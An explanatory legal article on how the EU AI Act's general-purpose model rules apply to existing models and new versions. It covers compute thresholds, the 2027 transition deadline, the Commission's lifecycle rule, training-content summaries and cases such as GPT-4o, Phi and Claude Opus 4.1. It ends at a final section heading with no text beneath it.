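# The EU AI Act and existing AI models: transition rules and the treatment of new versions

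## What the AI Act requires of AI models, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Chapter V sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the European market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models that came onto the market since 2 August 2025 must comply from the day of their release.

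Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the model rules, and its AI Office supervises compliance. Many of the Act's definitions are open to interpretation, so the Commission published its reading of them, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, in July 2025, two weeks before the rules began to apply. The guidelines set out several tests that companies now use to work out whether the rules cover them, and from when.

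### Models, systems and providers

Under the AI Act, an AI model is a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a large language model is an AI model, and a chatbot or a tool for ranking job applicants that uses it is an AI system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will usually also count as a system, because it has some form of interface.

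One product can therefore fall under both sets of rules. A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has also placed the model on the market, so it must meet the duties for models as well as any duties for systems. The two sets of rules apply from different dates, and the dates for systems have changed since the Act passed.

The rules for models bind only the provider, whereas the rules for systems also bind others, including importers, distributors and organisations that use a system. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company, public body or person that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or paid.

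A company can be the provider of a model it did not train. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, the European Commission treats A as the provider. If A uploads its model to an online repository that company C hosts, A is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission leaves open that it may be the consortium itself. An employer who buys staff licences for a model already available in the EU is not a provider and has no duty under the Act to check that the model complies. A company that changes another company's model can become the provider of the changed version, but only if the change is large.

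The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or in a third country. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 2, which sets this rule. Providers outside the EU have one additional duty, which is to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Some open-source models are exempt from this duty.

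### Placing a model on the market

Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying a model free of charge can be a commercial activity, and an open-source release can count as placing on the market. The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research.

According to the European Commission, a provider can put a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a software library or a cloud service, posting it for download, handing over a physical copy, or installing it on a customer's own machines. Putting the model inside a web chatbot or a mobile app also counts.

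Under the last item on the list, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it supplies to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The rules may therefore still apply to a developer's strongest model even if the developer keeps it in-house. Much depends on what "essential" means, and the Commission offers no worked example.

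The Commission also considers a model placed on the EU market when a developer supplies it to a customer outside the EU and the customer sells a product containing it in the EU. It treats the original developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products meant for the EU. The customer then becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties.

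The date of this first release in the EU determines which deadline applies, regardless of when the model was trained. A developer that finished training a model in June 2025 and released it in the EU that September had to comply from September. Some providers had trained a model by 2 August 2025 but not yet released it in the EU, or were still training or planning to train one. The Commission asked those that foresaw difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, but did not offer them the two-year transition. By the same logic, an earlier launch outside the EU does not qualify a model for the transition. A model on sale in the United States from May 2025 that first became available in the EU in October 2025 counts as an October release.

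### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model in words. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and lends itself to integration into many other products. A company cannot easily check its own model against that description, so the European Commission added a rough numerical test. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if two things are true:

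- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, usually abbreviated FLOP);
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The amount of computation is a proxy for size because it is typically proportional to the number of a model's parameters (the values adjusted during training) multiplied by the number of training examples. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. It singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives them so wide a range of abilities.

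The numerical test can wrongly include or exclude a model, in which case the definition in the Act prevails. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech meets the numerical test because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about models that only compose songs or sharpen images. A chess program trained on the same scale does not meet the numerical test, because it generates neither language nor pictures. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations handles a wide range of tasks well and is therefore general-purpose.

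The Act sets a much higher threshold for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a hundred times the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, which appears only in the Commission's guidelines and not in the Act.

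Providers also count computation differently for the two figures. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the provider counts only the computation that directly updated the model's parameters. To find out whether a model has crossed 10^25, it counts nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments whose results were discarded. When a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, which is known as distillation, the computation used to train the larger model does not count either. This last exclusion could matter a good deal, since a distilled model may be very capable for the amount of computation counted. Providers may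 choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. To contest this, the provider must show that the model does not match the most advanced models, and that comparison will change as models improve. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason for taking a model out of the category. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

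### What every model provider must do

Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties. Each requires a document for a different audience, and only one of the four documents has to be public. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows the current text, as amended up to 27 July 2026.

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must describe the model, how it trained and tested it, and the results of its evaluations, and must keep the description up to date. It hands this over to the AI Office and to national authorities when they ask for it.
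- **Information for companies building on the model.** A business that wants to integrate the model into its own product must receive enough to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider may protect trade secrets.
- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular it must identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data. Article 53 does not require it to publish the policy.
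- **A training-content summary.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office.

Outsiders can therefore check very little of a company's compliance directly. Anyone can see whether the summary is missing, but only the authorities can find out whether the technical documentation is missing, and only by requesting it.

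Open-source models get a partial exemption, unless they pose systemic risk. The provider need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses if the licence lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The provider must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, because an open release does not in itself reveal what data the model was trained on. The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open source" suggests, since the European Commission excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users.

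Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against theft and attack.

### The timetable for models

Four dates govern the duties of model providers.

| Date | What takes effect | Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Models placed on the EU market since then |
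|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | No model duties yet | Not yet released |
| 2 August 2025 | The model rules begin to apply | Two-year transition begins | Duties apply from the day of release |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines | Transition continues | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The transition ends | Providers must comply | No change |

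Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of newly released models had a legal duty to comply, but the European Commission could not yet penalise them. The Commission promised to treat signatories of its Code of Practice who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. But it stated that the duties applied even without enforcement, and that from 2 August 2026 it would fine providers not fully compliant on that date.

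Article 111(3) sets the transition rule for earlier models. If a general-purpose model reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act's obligations "by 2 August 2027". The timeline on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page states that these providers must comply by that date, although the phrase "take the necessary steps" sounds softer than a plain order to comply. Article 111(3) refers to the Act's obligations in general, so the transition covers both the four duties in Article 53 and the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

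Although the sentence is addressed to providers, the extra time applies to each model separately. A company that released one model in March 2025 and an unrelated one in March 2026 has until August 2027 to bring the older model into compliance, but has had no transition period for the newer one. Related models are more difficult, because the Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. The transition postpones only the AI Act's own requirements. For instance, the provider of an earlier model must already comply with copyright law, even though it does not yet need the written copyright policy that Article 53 requires.

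The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, but gave model providers no extra time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, replaces paragraph 2 of Article 111 and adds a paragraph 4, both of which concern systems, but does not change paragraph 3. It also changes several of the starting dates in Article 113, but not the date of 2 August 2025 for the model rules. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text, which merges the amendments into the original law, as it stood on 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force. In that version, paragraph 3 of Article 111 still has the date of 2 August 2027.

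### How much weight the guidelines and the Code carry

The guidelines do not bind providers, but they set out the interpretation of the Act on which the European Commission will base its enforcement. A company may follow a different interpretation, but it risks having to defend it against the Commission and perhaps in court. Even a company that follows the guidelines has no assurance that the Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, would agree with them. The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change.

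How secure a rule is therefore depends on its source. The four duties, the 10^25 presumption and the deadline of 2 August 2027 are in the Act, and changing them takes a formal legal act (for the 10^25 figure, the Commission can adopt one itself). The 10^23 test and the rule for deciding whether an updated model is a new one are the Commission's own interpretations. The rule on updated models often determines how long the transition lasts in practice.

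The Code of Practice describes concrete measures providers can take to meet their duties. Independent experts drew it up in consultation with companies and other interested groups. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all model providers, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

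When a company signs the Code, the Commission focuses on whether the company is keeping to it, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the subjects in that chapter. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other adequate means that it meets them, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information.

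Signing the Code does not prove compliance. Under Article 53, only European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that EU bodies draw up for product law, give a provider a legal presumption that it complies. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist. The Omnibus changed the Code's position slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The amended paragraph no longer lets the Commission approve a code by a formal act and so give it general validity across the EU.

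## When an updated model counts as a new model

Developers usually keep training a model after its first release and offer the results under new version numbers. With each release, the provider must work out whether it has changed a model already on the EU market or placed a new one there. This determines whether the provider needs to amend the existing documents or prepare separate ones. For model families that began before 2 August 2025, it also affects which deadline applies.

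### What the Act leaves open

The AI Act does not say how much a model can change before it becomes a different model. Its definition of a general-purpose model concerns what a model can do. Each model is placed on the market only once, but a company cannot identify that date without knowing which releases count as the same model.

The Act comes closest to an answer in Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. It says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. The word "may" suggests that fine-tuning does not always produce a new model, but the recital gives no test for deciding when it does. It also does not say whether it matters who does the fine-tuning.

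Other recitals are relevant but do not settle the question. Under recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification should be limited to that modification, and one way to meet them is to add details of the new training data to the existing documentation. Under recitals 114 and 115, providers of models with systemic risk should manage risks and security throughout the model's lifecycle, but neither recital defines when a lifecycle begins or ends. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties, so even a clear sentence in one of them would not have resolved the matter.

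### The Commission's answer

Section 2.2 of the Commission's guidelines fills the gap with a lifecycle rule. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July 2025 and enacted them that November, according to BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a summary by Marta Fasan of the University of Trento. The rule is in paragraphs 21 to 23 of the adopted text, but in paragraphs 22 to 24 of a July 2025 copy still in circulation.

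Under paragraph 22, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, which the European Commission describes as the foundational training run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning and other improvements may follow. Anything the provider, or a contractor acting on its behalf, then does to develop the model is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model, whether the work happens before or after release.

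Under paragraph 22, a model remains the same model however long its provider keeps training it and however much computation that takes, because the Commission set no upper limit. The rule covers only the original provider and those acting for it. Another company that modifies the model faces a separate test, based mainly on whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

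The Commission gives a practical reason. Developers build models through many connected steps, and it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. The Commission mentions three techniques that make this boundary unclear: distillation, quantisation (storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision so that it costs less to run) and merging (combining the parameters of several models).

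Faced with this difficulty, the Commission chose to read "model" broadly. It did not argue that later training leaves a model essentially unchanged.

The Commission also did not explain how the rule fits with recital 97. The guidelines quote the recital's phrase about "new models" in their section on changes by other companies, but not in their section on lifecycles. The Commission therefore appears to read the phrase as applying mainly to other companies, although the recital does not limit it to them.

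Some cases remain uncertain. Paragraph 22 does not expressly state that a second large pre-training run produces a second model, though this follows if each lifecycle begins with such a run. The answer is less clear when a developer takes an existing model's parameters and trains them further in another very large run on general data. This training comes after the first pre-training run, which suggests the same model, but it may also build general capabilities on a large amount of data, which is how the Commission describes pre-training. Merging models from different pre-training runs raises a similar problem. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Commission gave no exhaustive method for deciding when a modification results in a new model.

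### What the rule means for each duty

Paragraph 23 applies the rule to each duty. The provider must draw up the technical documentation, and the information for companies building on the model, once for each model and then keep both up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. After a round of fine-tuning, for example, it does not need to start a new file, but it must revise the description of the training process and add the new evaluation results.

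The copyright policy must apply throughout each model's lifecycle. A provider that collects more web data to improve a released model must therefore respect rights holders' opt-outs for that data too. The Commission allows a provider to use one policy for all its models, so whether an update counts as a new model makes little difference to this duty in practice.

Providers must also produce a training-content summary for each model. The guidelines leave it to the template to specify when the summary must be updated. For models with systemic risk, providers must also assess and reduce risks continuously. The Commission expects them to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

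Training computation also accumulates over a model's lifecycle. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 operations must keep tracking the total during further training, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. An update can therefore bring a model into the systemic-risk category without making it a new model.

### The stricter draft of April 2025

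Three months before the final guidelines, the Commission consulted the public on a draft that treated providers' own updates differently. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* separated "distinct models" from "model versions". The draft stated that a new large pre-training run always led to a distinct model. A provider could also create a distinct model by modifying an existing one with enough computation.

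The draft set two thresholds for such modifications. For the duties of all model providers, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the 10^22 that the draft proposed as the test for a general-purpose model. For the safety duties, a modification had to change the systemic risk significantly, which the AI Office presumed above about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold. A smaller modification produced only another version of the same model.

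Both thresholds were fixed, whatever the size of the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the lower threshold was only 0.03% of the original computation. Many routine updates to the largest models would probably have exceeded it, and each would have needed its own documentation and summary. An update could also exceed only the lower threshold. One that used 10^23 operations, for example, would have counted as a distinct model for documentation purposes but only as a new version for safety purposes.

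The final guidelines dropped both thresholds for the original provider. Under the draft, modifications by the same entity could create a new model, according to a table comparing the two versions in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines kept a computation threshold only for other companies and changed how it works.

The Commission did not say why it made this change. It did say that it raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 operations because several of the examples behind the lower figure were research models from non-commercial groups. The final text gives only a general reason for its treatment of providers' own updates, which is that models are hard to tell apart.

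Another likely reason comes from the European Commission's defence of the threshold for other companies. The Commission argues that when an outsider heavily modifies a model, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change, so someone else has to take on the duties. That problem does not arise when a provider modifies its own model, because it knows what it has changed and already has the duties.

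The draft also stated more openly that the approach was provisional. The AI Office wrote that the focus on the large pre-training run was "especially likely to change" as technology developed, and that pre-training still made up the vast majority of the computation used to train the most advanced models. Section 2.2 of the final guidelines contains neither remark, though the guidelines as a whole remain open to revision.

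### How the training-content summary handles versions

The rules on updating the summary are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published six days after the guidelines. The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. The summary must appear on the provider's official website and wherever else the provider distributes the model, such as an online repository.

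If the provider later trains the model on data that the summary does not reflect, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data calls for a "materially significant" update, a phrase the notice does not define. The European Commission also says in its FAQ on the template that the provider should publish the updated summary in parallel with the modified model. This fits awkwardly with a six-month interval, since a modified model may come out a few weeks after the last update. The cautious course is to publish both on the same day.

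One summary can cover several models or versions if its content would be identical for all of them, but it must name each one. Where the content differs and a later release builds on a model already on the EU market, the later summary need only describe the data the provider added. It must also name the original model and link to that model's summary. A reader may therefore have to follow a chain of links to find out everything that went into a recent version.

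The summary template has fields for the versioned name of every model covered, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", and for any models already on the EU market from which the provider made the current one. It also has fields for links to earlier editions of the summary, the date of the last update, and the date the provider placed each model or version on the market.

The template's request for a date for each version is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. If a later version is the same model, then the provider placed the model on the market only once, with the first release, and the version has no separate date. The template keeps the draft's distinction between models and versions, which the final lifecycle rule largely removed. The most sensible reading is that providers should report when each version became available, and that doing so neither makes each version a new model nor concedes that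 it is one.

### Four releases from one company

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases Heron 1, Heron 1.1, Heron 2 and Heron 2.1 in the EU during 2026, after the model rules began to apply. The first three models come from one large pre-training run, and the fourth comes from another.

| Release | How the developer made it | New model? | What it must publish or update |
|---|---|---|---|
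| Heron 1, February | Large pre-training run and first fine-tuning, 4 × 10^24 operations in total | Yes | Draw up the documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary by the day of release |
| Heron 1.1, April | More fine-tuning of Heron 1 on new data, 5 × 10^22 operations | No | Update the documentation; update the summary within six months, or sooner if the new data is material |
| Heron 2, September | Heavy reinforcement learning on Heron 1.1, 7 × 10^24 operations | No | Update the documentation with the new training and test results; update the summary if there is new data to report |
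| Heron 2.1, November | A fresh large pre-training run | Yes | Draw up new documentation and publish a summary for this model by the day of release |

For Heron 1.1, the developer can either revise the Heron 1 summary or publish a short summary of the new fine-tuning data with a link to the original summary. If it had only compressed Heron 1 to run faster, without training on anything new, the existing summary could cover both releases as long as it named both.

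Heron 2 is the most striking case because it is still the same model as Heron 1, even though it may be far better at programming or mathematics. Its developer used more computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did, than on all the earlier training. The summary has to cover data from all stages of training, and the template has places for feedback that AI models generated and for data that people produced for reinforcement learning. But if the developer mostly ran more attempts at tasks it had already reported, the summary might barely change. The summary describes the training data and has no section on abilities, so the public could see a nearly identical document for a much stronger product. The developer would have to show the difference in its documentation for the authorities and for business customers.

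The computation for the first three releases totals about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Heron 2 has therefore crossed the threshold for presumed systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties. The developer should have foreseen this when it planned the reinforcement learning. If it did, the two-week notification period began well before September.

Heron 2.1 has the smallest name change, but it is the only version after Heron 1 that counts as a new model. The developer can keep its copyright policy. It can reuse text from an earlier summary where the data is the same, and if all the content were identical, one summary could cover both models. The count of training computation starts again, except that any computation used to generate non-public training data for the new model still counts.

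Under the April draft, all four releases would have counted as distinct models for documentation and summaries, because even the fine-tuning for Heron 1.1 used more than 3 × 10^21 operations. Heron 2 would also have passed the draft's higher threshold. Under the final guidelines, the answer can also depend on who does the training. If another company had carried out the same reinforcement learning on its own account, the Commission would normally treat that company as the provider of a modified model, with its own duties, because the training would have used far more than a third of the original computation.

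### How well the rule works

The rule's main advantage is that providers can apply it easily. A provider knows when it began a large pre-training run because it had to plan the run and reserve hardware for it. It does not have to measure the computation behind every later update or judge whether the model's abilities have changed enough to matter. Because the duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, a provider cannot treat an update as too small to report. The final rule also removes any reason to split a large modification into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, as a provider might have been tempted to do under the draft.

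Outsiders are in a much weaker position because they usually cannot see which pre-training run a product is based on, and the documents that the Act makes public do not reliably show it. The template's question about a model's origin covers only models already on the EU market, so a developer that pre-trains a base model, keeps it in-house and releases two products made from it may have no released ancestor to name. Checking whether two products share a summary does not resolve the question either, since different models may share one if the content is identical, and versions of one model may each have their own.

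A model's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it counts as new. Companies choose names for commercial reasons, and nothing in the guidelines ties a version number to a pre-training run. As with Heron, a company can use a whole-number change for an old model with more training and a decimal change for a new model. A journalist or customer who wants to know which rules apply to a product has to rely on what the company discloses.

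The more basic objection is that the rule gives so much weight to one stage of training. When the AI Office drafted it, pre-training accounted for nearly all the computation, so it made sense to identify a model by its pre-training run. As developers use more computation in later stages, the pre-training run becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do. The Commission already accepts this reasoning when another company makes the changes. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original computation to alter a model significantly, and the effect on the model is the same when the original provider makes the modification.

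General EU product law raises a similar doubt. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, says that a product may count as new after important changes or overhauls meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission relies on that passage to explain why other companies can become providers. But the passage, as quoted, applies regardless of who changed the product. A court could use it, together with recital 97, to find that a provider's own overhaul had produced a new model.

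The objection is much weaker for a model first released since August 2025, because the duties already apply and the provider must keep its documents current whether or not an update counts as a new model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also reassess the risks as it changes. Whether the update counts as a new model then mostly affects paperwork. For a model first released before August 2025, calling an update the same model could also postpone the duties themselves, so the provider has more to gain from reading "same model" broadly.

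The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026. In early May, the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the original text. In late August, after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still described duties that run from the start of pre-training through all later development, including changes after release.

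## Models released before August 2025, and later releases built on them

A company that simply keeps selling a model from before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline is less clear for a new release that a company made from such a model after the rules began to apply.

### What OpenAI and Google owe for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release in March 2025 and as a finished product that June. Customers in the EU could use both models before August 2025, so both are earlier models, regardless of which Gemini release counts as placing it on the market.

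OpenAI and Google do not yet have to produce any of the Act's required model documents for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This includes summaries of the models' training content, and the European Commission cannot fine the companies for not publishing them. In August 2026, after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun, its *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave 2 August 2027 as the date from which the Act applies to models released before August 2025.

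The companies also did not have to notify the European Commission of these models in August 2025 as models with systemic risk. The two-week notification deadline the Commission set that month applied only to models that providers intended to release after 2 August.

By 2 August 2027, each company must meet all four duties in Article 53 for its model, including publishing a summary of the model's training content. Both models probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. If so, the companies must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55.

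The safety duties may not last long for models of this age. When a provider contests the systemic-risk category, the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. By August 2027, GPT-4o will be more than three years old, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the model no longer belongs in the category. OpenAI would still have to notify the Commission and supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the safety duties would apply until the Commission agreed.

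### Lost records and past training

Developers trained the earlier models before the Commission published its template for the training-content summary, so they may not have kept all the records it requires. Some also collected data in ways their new copyright policies would not allow. Section 5.3 of the guidelines makes allowances for both problems.

Under that section, providers of earlier models do not have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, where this is not possible for past actions. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For example, a developer that collected web pages in 2023 without checking for the opt-outs its copyright policy must now respect does not have to retrain the model without those pages. The relief applies only to the AI Act, so rights holders can still sue under copyright law.

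The final wording is clumsy because, read literally, it makes the relief depend on whether retraining is possible, and a company with enough money can nearly always retrain a model. The April 2025 draft was clearer. In it, the AI Office ruled out requiring retraining where a provider could not apply copyright measures to past actions, which is true of any data collection that has already happened. The Commission probably still means this, since nothing else in the final text suggests a stricter policy.

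Section 5.3 also lets a provider leave out information about training data that is no longer available, or that the provider could retrieve only with disproportionate effort. The provider must disclose and justify the gap in its summary and its copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries adds the condition that the provider must have made its best efforts to supply the information.

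The provider therefore still has to publish a summary. If it has lost some of its records, it must describe the rest of the data and explain what is missing. Even a provider that had lost all its records would have to publish a document explaining the loss, and a provider that published nothing would be in breach from 2 August 2027.

The best-efforts condition also makes waiting risky. Providers have known the deadline since the Act became law in 2024 and have had the template since July 2025. A company that deleted its data records in 2026 and reported them unavailable in 2027 would have a weak case. So would a provider that lacked records of data added to an earlier model in later rounds of training, because it could have recorded that data from the start.

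The relief does not extend to the safety duties. Section 5.3 contains no similar allowance for a provider that has not evaluated an earlier model or secured it against theft.

### Microsoft's early summaries for its Phi models

In late 2025, before the deadline, Microsoft published summaries for several models in its Phi family, a series of small language models that anyone can download.

| Model | Release date given by Microsoft | Date of the summary |
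|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 12 December 2023 | 4 December 2025 |
| Phi-3 (eight versions) | 21 May 2024 | 10 December 2025 |
| Phi-4 | 12 December 2024 | 24 November 2025 |

Microsoft released all of these models before August 2025, so it published the summaries about 20 months before it had to. One document can cover many versions. For example, Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct / data_summary_card.md* (2025) covers three sizes of Phi-3 and several variants of each.

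Microsoft (2025) published a summary for Phi-2, although the model may not need one. The summary describes the training data as a mixture of filtered web pages and text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). Using the estimate in the guidelines' annex of roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, which is below the Commission's 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model.

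The Phi-4 summary shows how a provider might use the relief for missing information. One question is whether the developer obtained unlicensed private datasets from third parties such as data intermediaries. Microsoft (2025) replied that it could not provide this information because the underlying data was unavailable, and gave "loss, corruption, or other access limitations" as examples of possible causes. This discloses the gap but barely justifies it, because a reader cannot tell which of these happened or why Microsoft could not answer from its contracts and invoices.

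Other parts of the summary lack detail. Microsoft confirms that it used public datasets but does not name any. AIAL's *Phi-4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the document a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. The lab found no section on scraped web data and only a generic statement where the section on user data should have been. The relief would not excuse these omissions, because Microsoft neither states nor justifies them, but Microsoft has until August 2027 to correct them. Rights holders can still learn from the summary that Microsoft licensed some of the data commercially and stopped collecting data for the model in June 2024.

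### Models withdrawn before August 2027

Some earlier models will leave the market before the deadline. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the model was still on the market at that point because developers and businesses could build on it through OpenAI's API.

The Act is unclear about what a provider owes after withdrawing a model completely. Article 111(3) applies to providers of models that "have been placed on the market" before 2 August 2025. Read literally, this includes models that were later withdrawn, so OpenAI would owe a summary for GPT-4o in August 2027 even if nobody could use the model by then. Section 5.3 of the guidelines contains no exception for withdrawn models.

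However, most of the duties make little sense for a model that nobody can use. No business would need information on how to build on it, and its use would pose no continuing risk to assess. The Commission describes a model's lifecycle as its development, market availability and use. If a model runs only on the provider's own servers, all three can end on the day the provider switches it off, so the provider could reasonably argue that its duties end then too.

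That argument is weakest for the training-content summary, which is partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. An author whose books were used to train a model may want to know this even after the model has been withdrawn. The Commission is unlikely to prioritise old, withdrawn models, but a careful provider would keep its records until the legal position is clear.

Downloadable models are harder to withdraw. Microsoft could remove Phi-4 from online repositories, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, so the model's lifecycle would arguably continue.

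A provider may also retire one version of a model while it keeps selling another from the same pre-training run. Under the lifecycle rule, the model is still on the market, so by August 2027 the provider would need documents covering both the original pre-training and the later work.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the model rules began to apply. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which generates and edits images, later that month. Each had an apparent predecessor already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first half of that year.

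Under the lifecycle rule, a later release counts as the same model if it came from the same large pre-training run as the earlier one. Anthropic announced Opus 4.1 as an upgrade to Opus 4, and Google named its image model after Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither fact proves a shared run. A shared run seems likely for Opus 4.1, since it came out less than three months after Opus 4. It is less certain for the image model, because Google could have pre-trained it separately to produce a different kind of output.

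In December 2026, the *GPAI Training Transparency* page from AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, listed Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image among models that need a summary but for which the lab could not find one. The lab calls this analysis preliminary. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are not on the list, which is consistent with the later deadline for earlier models. Whether Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image belong on it depends on how one reads the Act. The same question arises for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

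### The case for the 2027 deadline

On one reading, a later release shares the earlier model's deadline if the same provider made both from the same pre-training run. The most direct support is in section 5.3 of the guidelines, where the European Commission quotes the transition rule, adds that it covers earlier models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and refers readers to the lifecycle rule. The April draft's section on the transition had no such sentence, so the Commission seems to have added it deliberately.

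The European Commission later applied this reasoning to current releases. In its FAQ as of April 2026, it said the transition might still apply to a release "happening now", because a release with a new name is not necessarily a new model. A provider whose release that month qualified would have had almost 16 months before the duties began.

The law firm Clifford Chance had reached a similar view soon after the guidelines came out. Its *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) says the lifecycle rule supports the argument that a provider keeps the 2027 deadline when it modifies its own earlier model, unless the modification involves a new large pre-training run. The firm cautioned that the guidelines gave only partial answers and advised companies to weigh all the relevant documents.

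Another argument is that Article 111 treats models differently from systems. Paragraph 2 leaves most older high-risk AI systems outside the Act until their designs change significantly. Paragraph 3, on models, has no such condition, which may mean that legislators wanted an earlier model to keep its extra time even after large changes. But they may have included the condition in paragraph 2 because many older systems could otherwise stay outside the Act for good, whereas providers of earlier models must comply in 2027 in any case.

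### The case for duties from the day of release

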